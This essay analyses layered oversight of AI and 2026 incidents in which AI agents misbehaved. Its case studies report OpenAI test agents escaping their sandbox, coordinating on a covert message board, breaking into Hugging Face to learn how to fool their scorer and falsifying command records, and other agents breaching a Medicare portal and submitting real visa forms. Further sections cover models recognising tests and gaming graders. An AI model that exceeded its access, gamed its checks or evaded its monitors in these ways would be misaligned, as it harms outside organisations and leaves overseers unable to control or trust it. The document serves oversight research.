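There is also evidence from language models, which developers often use to judge other models' answers. A panel of these judges is a small detection system with several layers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave such panels pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set, three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on average, while five small models that anyone can download were right 66% of the time. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.56 among the leading models and 0.20 among the small ones, where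 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Even so, the leading models' majority vote was wrong on 6.7% of the pairs, compared with 29.5% for the small models.

Those are majority errors, which are a milder failure than every judge being wrong, but the correlation still did some harm. On 300 safety pairs from a second set, the leading models' advantage in accuracy shrank to 71% against 65%, while their errors remained about twice as correlated (0.60 against 0.29). A majority vote of the leading models was right 68% of the time, and a majority vote of the small models 69%. The small models had two more votes, which may have helped them, but the overlap in the leading models' errors seems to have cancelled out their advantage.

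Researchers often deliberately leave error frequency out of their measures of correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong, so that two good models don't seem correlated merely because both are usually right. More accurate models were still more correlated by this measure. It is a sensible way to measure how much errors coincide, but it doesn't show how often a panel will fail.

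### Pairs of overseers and all of them

Even a measure of how often overseers miss the same hazards can mislead if it only compares them two at a time. Suppose three overseers, A, B and C, each miss half of all hazards, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as they would if their misses were independent. With these rates, it is possible that no hazard gets past all three, or that a quarter of hazards do. The first happens if hazards come in four equally common kinds: one that only A and B miss, one that only A and C miss, one that only B and C miss, and one that nobody misses. The second happens if the four kinds are one that only A misses, one that only B misses, one that only C misses, and one that all three miss.

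Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that, in general, pairwise correlation can't determine how often all the members of a group fail together, and measures how much this matters. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted between 2.1% and 2.6%. Seventeen is a small number, but the lower end of the margin of error is 3.0%, still above the predictions. Chen attributes the excess to some problems that all the models fail together. The beta factor represents this kind of event, so it is a better tool here than a correlation coefficient.

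However, a high rate of joint failure doesn't prove that the overseers share anything. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking software for security flaws, warns that mixing easy and hard tasks can make separate attempts look correlated when they are not. Suppose half of all hazards are easy, so that each overseer misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50%. If four overseers work independently, they all miss the same hazard 3.1% of the time, almost entirely because of the hard hazards. That is nearly four times the 0.8% we would get by treating all hazards as equally difficult and multiplying the overseers' overall miss rates of 30%.

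If overseers miss the same things because they depend on the same report, a separate source of information will help. If the hazards are hard to see, the overseers need better methods, and making them more different may do little. Hossain and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by adjusting for how hard each pair was for the small models. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed on RewardBench (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety pairs. So difficulty, at least as measured by small models, probably doesn't explain most of the correlation there.

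### The time window

So far we have considered only whether a layer notices and acts, but a correct warning can also come too late. A layer can prevent harm only if its detection delay plus its response delay is shorter than its window. Slides by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research organisation, give the same condition for protecting sites against intruders, where the window is the time the intruder needs to finish.

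*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* turns this condition into a probability. Suppose harm arrives at a random moment, at a constant rate α, detection arrives at a constant rate γ, and the response takes a fixed time *m*. The probability of prevention is then

γ/(α + γ) × e^(−αm)

The first factor is the chance that detection comes before the harm. The second is the chance that, after detection, the harm still hasn't happened when the response is finished. In the paper's example, which uses made-up rates, harm takes 50 seconds on average, detection 10 seconds and the response 30 seconds. The defenders prevent 45.7% of harms. Instant detection would raise that only to 54.9%, while an instant response would raise it to 83.3%. The percentages would be the same if the times were in days or weeks with the same ratios.

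As with the formula for joint failure, other inputs reverse the result. If detection takes 100 seconds on average and the response takes 5, the defenders prevent 30.2% of harms. Making the response instant raises that to 33.3%, while making detection instant instead raises it to 90.5%.

Timing also makes the two kinds of failure hard to tell apart. Suppose a window lasts an hour, an overseer understands the danger after 50 minutes, and its response takes 20. The overseer misses the window by 10 minutes, which could be due to late detection or slow response. A reasonable rule is to compare the 10 minutes that were left with the fastest response a well-prepared overseer could have managed. If five minutes was achievable, the response failed. If nobody could have responded in less than 15, the detection came too late. The rule requires an estimate of the fastest achievable response, which hardly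 anyone has measured for AI incidents.

Besides detecting and responding faster, the Sandia slides list another remedy, making the intruder's task take longer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that write code. A developer might promise to take down any agent that it confirms to be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it, but the agent's code may already have reached a product by then. The paper proposes holding all of the agent's code until it has passed review, so that a slow reviewer delays the code without delaying the protection. If a problem comes to light after the code has passed, the take-down also includes tracing everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state and pulling it out for rechecking, which helps only if the code hasn't done its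 damage yet.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes four identical layers that can all act, but few real overseers can act. With the starting inputs, joint failure occurs 25.7% of the time. If only one layer can act, that rises to 47.5% when the others warn it and 60.0% when they don't. Sharing warnings therefore reduces joint failure by more than twelve percentage points when only one layer can act, compared with less than three when all four can.

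The beta factor also can't represent failures shared by only some of the parts. According to Rausand's slides, a failure in this model affects either one part or all of them, never two out of four. But a developer's safety team and an outside evaluator may well rely on the same logs while a regulator relies on complaints from users. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation across the whole panel could fall while its majority decisions got worse. The average correlation across all the overseers can therefore look reassuringly low because a few of them share a serious blind spot that the rest don't.

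The formula also assumes that the two halves fail for unrelated reasons, but a company that stands to lose money from a finding may both look less hard for it and act on it more slowly. If every cause that blinds all four layers would also have kept them from acting, joint failures would drop from 25.7% to 20.9% with the starting inputs, because the two shared causes would affect the same cases instead of different ones. Correlation between layers is harmful because any one layer can be enough to stop a hazard. Noticing and acting are both necessary, however, so for fixed failure rates it is better if they fail on the same hazards.

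Repairing one half would then do little. Perfect detection would reduce joint failures from 20.9% to 20.6%, whereas it would reduce them by five percentage points if the causes were separate. Nearly all the newly noticed hazards would be ones that nobody would have acted on anyway.

Finally, unlike a valve, an overseer may become less likely to act when others are added, if it waits for them to act first. In the starting example, adding a fifth layer lowered joint failures from 25.7% to 25.0%. If adding it also raised each layer's private chance of inaction from 30% to 40%, joint failures would be 25.6%, almost the same as with four layers.

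## In the AI incidents of 2026, which half failed?

Past incidents can't provide real failure rates for the four-overseer example, because nobody counts the hazards that overseers stopped. But the dates recorded for several 2026 incidents show when each layer understood the hazard, when it acted, and which of the five steps (sense, interpret, pass on, decide, act) failed.

Four cases have such a trail. In three, AI agents took unrequested actions affecting outside organisations, and most overseers found out late. In the fourth, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, and anyone with an account on the social network X could see it happening.

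### Before the break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of exercises that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models can attack software. The models work as agents, running commands and using tools on their own in isolated computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. In July, some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt, they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes three times when its staff saw part of the trouble before the break-in.

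In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and internet access that the rules did not allow.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about network scanning in the research environment. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

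On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. The next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline within hours, revoked the agents' credentials, and on 6 July told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. Just after midnight GMT on 8 July, the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems.

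The leaders of the 5 July response had a detection failure at the interpreting step. They dealt quickly with the hazard they understood, a compromised server, but missed the larger one, that agents were cooperating to get past the company's controls. Their on-call colleagues had traced this cooperation eight days earlier.

The on-call staff are harder to classify. They noticed the activity, worked out what was going on, and then advised on whether to stop it, so the failure looks like a failure to decide well. But the classification depends on what people said at the time, and OpenAI's report gives the advice without the reasons for it. If the staff thought the agents were harmless, they never understood the hazard. More likely, they saw a risk and judged it acceptable in a test that was supposed to involve hacking, so this was probably a response failure.

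The May sighting of the agents belongs in the "unclear" category. What the team saw did not reach the people who led the response in July, so communication failed somewhere, but it is unknown whether the team thought the agents were a danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the report, concedes weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warnings. It also says that the wider implications of the board and the internet access were "not yet understood" as of early July.

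Reporters describe the failure differently. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, emphasizes inaction, reporting that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's own chronology, the advice to let a run continue came on 27 June, a month after the May sighting.

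Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a layer. If OpenAI is a single layer, this was a response failure, because it knew by 27 June that its agents were communicating and moving through its network, and it carried on. But if each group within OpenAI is a layer, one group decided badly and another never heard about the activity. Treating the groups separately is more useful here because they did not share what they knew, and so behaved like separate overseers. An outsider deciding whether to trust OpenAI could reasonably prefer to treat it as a single layer.

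OpenAI's chronology does not include an earlier warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 29 September, according to which two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. The Times saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously.

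If the account is right, the executives failed to respond for lack of will. Two people had told them plainly what was missing, so they had no strange signal to interpret. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the July evaluations. The company believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The employees may have been complaining about this gap, though the quoted passage doesn't make this clear. If they were, the decision not to act in the spring caused the detection failure in July.

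Paging the security team might not have stopped the agents, though. On 27 June, a tool raised the alarm and the people it alerted understood much of what was happening, but the run continued.

### Eight days in July

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, by Greenblatt's count, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not notice, although the traces were in its own systems, much as the evidence of Salem's first breaker failure was in the plant's own printout.

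Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", after an intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's longer report of 27 July, several security systems had produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the priority of the alerts or put them together in time. The company cut off the intruder's network access on 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

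Hugging Face failed at detection for about two days, at the interpreting step, and then responded well. It was the only layer that stopped anything. It could not identify whose agents they were, and it wrote in its post that the model behind them was still unknown.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and not from the Hugging Face intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again that day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, so each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

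The alert had nothing to do with the intrusion, which is a little alarming. If the agents had gone quiet after 13 July, OpenAI would have depended on Hugging Face to trace the attack back to it. With the server address, Hugging Face might well have done so, but nobody knows how long it would have taken.

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what was happening. It blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and had reportedly shut down every workload using the main model's family by 23 July, but staff found one more copy of a related model running on 29 July.

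Those in the remaining layers learned of the escape from the companies or the press. The European AI Office heard through a company blog post, if Benifei's complaint is correct. Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover an unreleased model. Journalists also relied on Hugging Face at first, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) came out on 20 July, a day before OpenAI's disclosure. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI's offices on 29 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts that METR had published a report in May on 44 incidents of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. But METR could not see the runs where this escape was taking place.

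Almost everything known about who knew what before July comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigators looked mainly at the week of the attack and did not examine how the company handled the incident. OpenAI also disclosed more over time. Its first disclosure, on 21 July, credited its security team with discovering the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). The May sighting and the 27 June advice became public five weeks later.

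### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia (still 18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics website operated by Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The dates come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

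OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the team sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to a Services Australia address that takes tip-offs from the public. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Agency staff opened the email at 2.12 pm the next day, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They started checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, around 19 September.

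Senior offices in the Australian government learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, or at least to document it, and another 29 to tell Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to inform those offices. Slow detection therefore accounted for close to 60% of the delay, and most of the rest was a failure to pass the information on.

The 29-day delay was a response failure by OpenAI, which knew and kept quiet. Its conduct in July suggests it could have acted sooner. It told JFrog about the Artifactory flaw one day after discovering the compromise, and told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The circumstances partly excuse the delay, since the July incidents were live, whereas in August staff were working through a huge backlog of old runs and would have wanted to check what the agent had done. That might explain a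 week or two, but it is harder to see why the message then went to a public mailbox. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the delay and the manner of the notification.

Nothing done in August or September could have undone the breach, since the agent was in the portal for about an hour at most. But other intruders could still use the hole in the website, and OpenAI's agents could have done the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI's silence mattered for the website because the people who could fix it did not know about the hole. As for the agents, only OpenAI could have changed how it ran them.

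Services Australia's detection failure lasted twelve weeks, and Hugging Face's lasted two days. The two organizations probably differ in skill, but they also had different amounts of evidence. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to work with, while the trace on the Medicare site was a single early-morning visit.

The AI Safety Institute was presumably the body in Canberra best equipped to understand that an AI agent had broken into a government system unprompted, yet it heard last. The email looked like a report of an ordinary software flaw, so it went through the usual channel for those.

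### Visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic disclosed several of its own incidents in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two with dates. In one, a model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

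In the other incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, about two months later, and told the police in early October, perhaps a week or two after that. So this is mainly a detection failure, and the evidence was again in the developer's own records. The police criticised the delay.

The model in the visa case was still filing forms in August, so nothing effective had been done after May. This was a response failure if Anthropic knew about the first batch before the second, and a detection failure if it found both afterwards. A detection failure fits better with the police tip case, where the company was also slow to notice and fairly quick to tell, but that is a guess about one case from another.

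Neither recipient was in a good position to catch the problem. Such offices receive tips and abandoned forms all the time, so a false tip or a half-finished visa application doesn't stand out. Affected third parties can receive an AI system's mistake without having any way to interpret it. Hugging Face was the exception because the intrusion was so large and so obviously hostile.

The US government reacted within days of the disclosure. A White House task force on AI said that developers must report incidents immediately, and soon afterwards three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. These steps concern future incidents, so they don't show how fast the government would act during one.

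### Grok, in public

The problem in the Grok case was easy to notice. In the last days of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. xAI owned both Grok and X.

By 4 January X knew about the problem, because it had warned that it would treat users who made illegal material with Grok like users who uploaded it. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers but left the separate Grok app unchanged. On 14 January it announced that Grok on X would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. xAI could have switched the function off on the first day, but the partial measure came five days after the warning and the broader one ten days after it.

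Governments had the same information at about the same time, but their responses varied a great deal. India's information technology ministry sent X an order on 2 January and gave it 72 hours to report back. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission said on 5 January that it was looking into the matter, ordered X to preserve documents on 8 January, and opened formal proceedings on 26 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January.

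Detection can't explain any of this variation, which reflects what each body was willing and legally able to do. X's first restriction came on the day Ofcom's deadline ran out, so the pressure may have worked, but India, Ofcom and the Commission had to wait for xAI to change its product. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service instead. Like the manual switch in a reactor, a block bypasses the part that may fail, in this case the company, but it works only within one country's borders.

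The slower regulators' conduct fits the definition of a response failure because images kept appearing and the harm grew daily during the exchange of letters. The label is harsh on Ofcom, which made contact within days.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the rule to each layer. "Aware" means the date by which the layer understood the hazard, not the date a trace of it first arrived.

| Case | Layer | Aware | Acted | Step that failed | Cause shared with another layer |
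|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI executives | Months before July (weak monitoring) | No | Decide (response) | Pressure to release on time |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI team that saw the agents | Late May, if it saw a danger | No step known | Unclear | Poor escalation inside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI on-call staff | 27 June | Let the run continue | Decide (probably response) | Poor escalation inside OpenAI |
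| Hugging Face | Leaders of the 5 July response | 20 July | 20 July | Interpret (detection) | Poor escalation inside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | By 13 July | 13 July | Interpret (detection) | None known |
| Hugging Face | EU AI Office | July, from a blog post | No enforcement powers until August | Sense (detection) | Reliance on company disclosure |
| Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research | After 21 July | 29 July | Sense (detection) | Reliance on company disclosure |
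| Medicare | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | Interpret, then pass on (both) | None known |
| Medicare | Services Australia | 11 to 15 September | From 14 September | Sense or interpret (detection) | Reliance on company disclosure |
| Medicare | Senior Australian offices | About 19 September | By 24 September | Sense (detection) | Reliance on company disclosure |
| Visa forms | Anthropic | By October | October | Unclear | None known |
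| Visa forms | US State Department | By October | Processed none of the forms | Unclear | Reliance on company disclosure |
| Police tip | Anthropic | Late September | Early October | Interpret (detection) | None known |
| Police tip | Philadelphia police | Early October | Too late to matter | Interpret (detection) | Reliance on company disclosure |
| Grok | xAI | By 4 January | 9 and 14 January | Decide (response) | None known |
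| Grok | India's IT ministry | 2 January | 2 January | Act (response) | Reliance on xAI to change Grok |
| Grok | Ofcom | 5 January | 5 and 12 January | Act (response) | Reliance on xAI to change Grok |
| Grok | European Commission | 5 January | 8 and 26 January | Decide (response) | Reliance on xAI to change Grok |
| Grok | Indonesia and Malaysia | Early January | 10 and 11 January | None, once they blocked Grok | None |

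Eight layers had detection failures and six had response failures, one of them only probable. OpenAI had both kinds in the Medicare case, three layers are unclear, and one row records a success. The small lead for detection failures depends on which cases are included. Without Grok, the counts are eight detection failures and two response failures. Adding one more scandal that unfolded in public would probably put response failures ahead.

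As the last column shows, six of the eight layers with detection failures depended on somebody else to tell them. The leaders of the 5 July response needed to hear from their colleagues. The AI Office, the outside evaluators, Services Australia, the senior offices in Canberra and the Philadelphia police needed to hear from a developer, directly or through one intermediary. Only Hugging Face and Anthropic (over the police tip) missed something they could realistically have noticed by themselves. The eight failures were therefore far from independent, and in terms of the beta factor, most were shared-cause failures.

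The dates only partly support the view that the developers' silence was the real failure and the detection failures merely resulted from it. Staff at OpenAI did hold back, or fail to pass on, what they knew in May, June and August. But for 54 of the days when Services Australia was unaware of the incident, OpenAI seems to have been unaware of it too, and Anthropic didn't know about the police tip for two months. Outside layers of oversight that depend on the developer will miss what it fails to detect as well as what it fails to report.

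Another way to compare the two halves is to ask what would have happened if every layer that didn't know about the hazard had learned of it immediately. The response times are discouraging. The agents at Hugging Face went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, while Services Australia took nearly three times as long to open an email. OpenAI's on-call staff had two weeks' notice of the break-in and recommended continuing. Better detection would have helped in the Medicare and police cases, mainly by shortening the time before somebody cleaned up. In the Hugging Face case, more people would have known, but it is far from certain that any of them would have stopped the run.

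### Why the sample is small and slanted

Four cases cannot establish a rate, especially when two came from the same company in the same summer. METR's May report alone listed 44 incidents, and very few have dates this good. All three agent cases also came from models that developers were training or testing, where safeguards were often lighter than in products on sale.

An incident enters the public record only if somebody eventually notices it. Hazards that no layer ever caught are therefore absent, and the sample understates detection failures. Hazards that an overseer caught and dealt with quickly are mostly absent too. Missed detections also hide some response failures. These biases run in opposite directions, and nobody knows their sizes.

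The companies that appear most often may also be the ones that searched hardest for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare breach and the false tip in their own records and reported them. A developer that never searched its old runs would have fewer known incidents.

The dates come largely from interested parties. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to a safety engineer, because it sets out what a company knew and when. A company that noticed a problem late looks careless, but one that knew and carried on may have to explain itself in court. Companies therefore have a reason to say that nobody understood an early sighting at the time, which makes a response failure look like a detection failure. In the Hugging Face case, the clearest evidence of a decision not to act came from two employees and a newspaper.

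## Why would several overseers miss the same AI hazard?

In the 2026 incidents, six of the eight layers that had detection failures could only have learned of the hazard from somebody else, usually the developer. That dependence is the best-documented reason why several overseers might miss the same hazard. They might also miss it because they run similar tests, and some AI models can tell when they are being tested. Other possible reasons are that overseers use AI models to read the evidence and that some overseers may prefer not to look.

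### What the developer shows

The investigators who studied the Hugging Face break-in had unusually good access, but OpenAI set most of the limits. Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR staff members agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate about what the agents did and why. The period in scope officially began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read came from the week of the attack. According to Greenblatt, they did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

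The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts, records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained over 100. They said that, apart from the cuts they noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

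Access to OpenAI's own records still let outsiders correct a mistake that several publications had made because they relied on the same early accounts. Journalists had believed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges having repeated this since July, and The Decoder also gave it as the goal. In fact, the agents had already worked out the answers and wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. Overseers can therefore use a developer's data without relying on its conclusions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) likewise reports that outside testers with deep access found gaps in the company's monitoring.

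But the investigators could only correct what was in scope, and that excluded what happened between 13 and 19 July, when agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI's account of this is short. Platformer cites podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents left copies of themselves running inside the company, though Patel doubts that they did. The breach inside OpenAI may have been the more dangerous half of the incident, because no outside victim could have noticed it.

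Agreement between the official accounts is also weaker confirmation than it looks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company used the METR and Redwood findings in its own analysis and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The investigators relied on records that OpenAI supplied.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups that will work inside the company: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for more access,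 and may ask for redactions. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined.

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce found a similar model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report. Journalists, other evaluators and any regulator that relies on published reports would not learn of the model from Transluce.

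Apollo is also limited in how it can talk with OpenAI staff and what it can publish from those conversations. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if employees who aren't on a pre-approved list contact Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other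 employees.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI runs it voluntarily, but insists that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The programme's four groups also provide less redundancy than their number suggests, because they have different jobs and many hazards will be visible to only one of them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities there. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests.

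Other developers control information too. When METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report in 2026, each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared, though none had editorial control. METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. A reviewer can find faults in such a report, but the report would omit any hazard that Anthropic never noticed.

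### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell outsiders what a company has not disclosed, as two at OpenAI did when they told *The New York Times* that their warnings had been ignored. If staff are afraid to talk, several layers of oversight lose this second source of information at once.

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing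 of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no details and did not link it to METR.

The researchers tell it differently. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave verbally was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, and that the company had granted this access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when asked. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

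In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the norms of the time. They write that internal policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time". They feared the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues and give OpenAI a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing outsiders' access.

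Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The company may have had good grounds that it cannot publish, and rules against sharing confidential material are common. Either way, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious. Employees who see METR's contact lose the job and hear no specific reason may decide to tell evaluators less. But the evidence that this has happened comes mostly from the dismissed researchers themselves. OpenAI also did not end its work with METR, which was among the four groups it signed up six weeks later.

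### Tests that models can recognise

Evaluators with good access may still get the same wrong answer if their tests share a weakness. For example, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents using tools, where mistakes can also do the most damage.

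Models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information that the user would want. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was in a test and more when it did not, so part of the drop may have come from the model getting better at spotting tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated audits. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases.

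In early 2026 Apollo tested preliminary versions of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In a sense this was a success, because Apollo knew that its tests had stopped working. The problem would have been harder to deal with if the model had recognised the tests without saying so.

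Apollo Research's more recent work with OpenAI points the same way. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over the user's instructions. The Hugging Face attack was an extreme case. The agents assumed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, though no such check existed. They plainly knew they were in a test, but this did not make them behave well. They were trying to look good to an imagined examiner, and about 7% of the transcripts, all from small-scale trials, contained falsified records of the commands they had run.

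Similar tests can make several evaluators miss the same dangerous model, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 50% chance of catching the model when it doesn't recognise their test. If it never recognises a test, all five miss it about 3% of the time. If it recognises each test 40% of the time, independently of the others, and behaves perfectly whenever it does, all five miss it about 17% of the time. If the tests are so alike that it recognises either all of them or none, that figure rises to about 42%, even though it still recognises each test 40% of the time.

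It is less certain how similar real tests are. The four groups inside OpenAI use different methods, and monitoring of ordinary use doesn't rely on staged situations. But all the evaluators struggle to build realistic scenarios in little time, and the same signs that a scenario is staged, such as an implausibly convenient temptation or a company with no history, can easily recur.

### AI models that check AI models

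The Hugging Face investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model.

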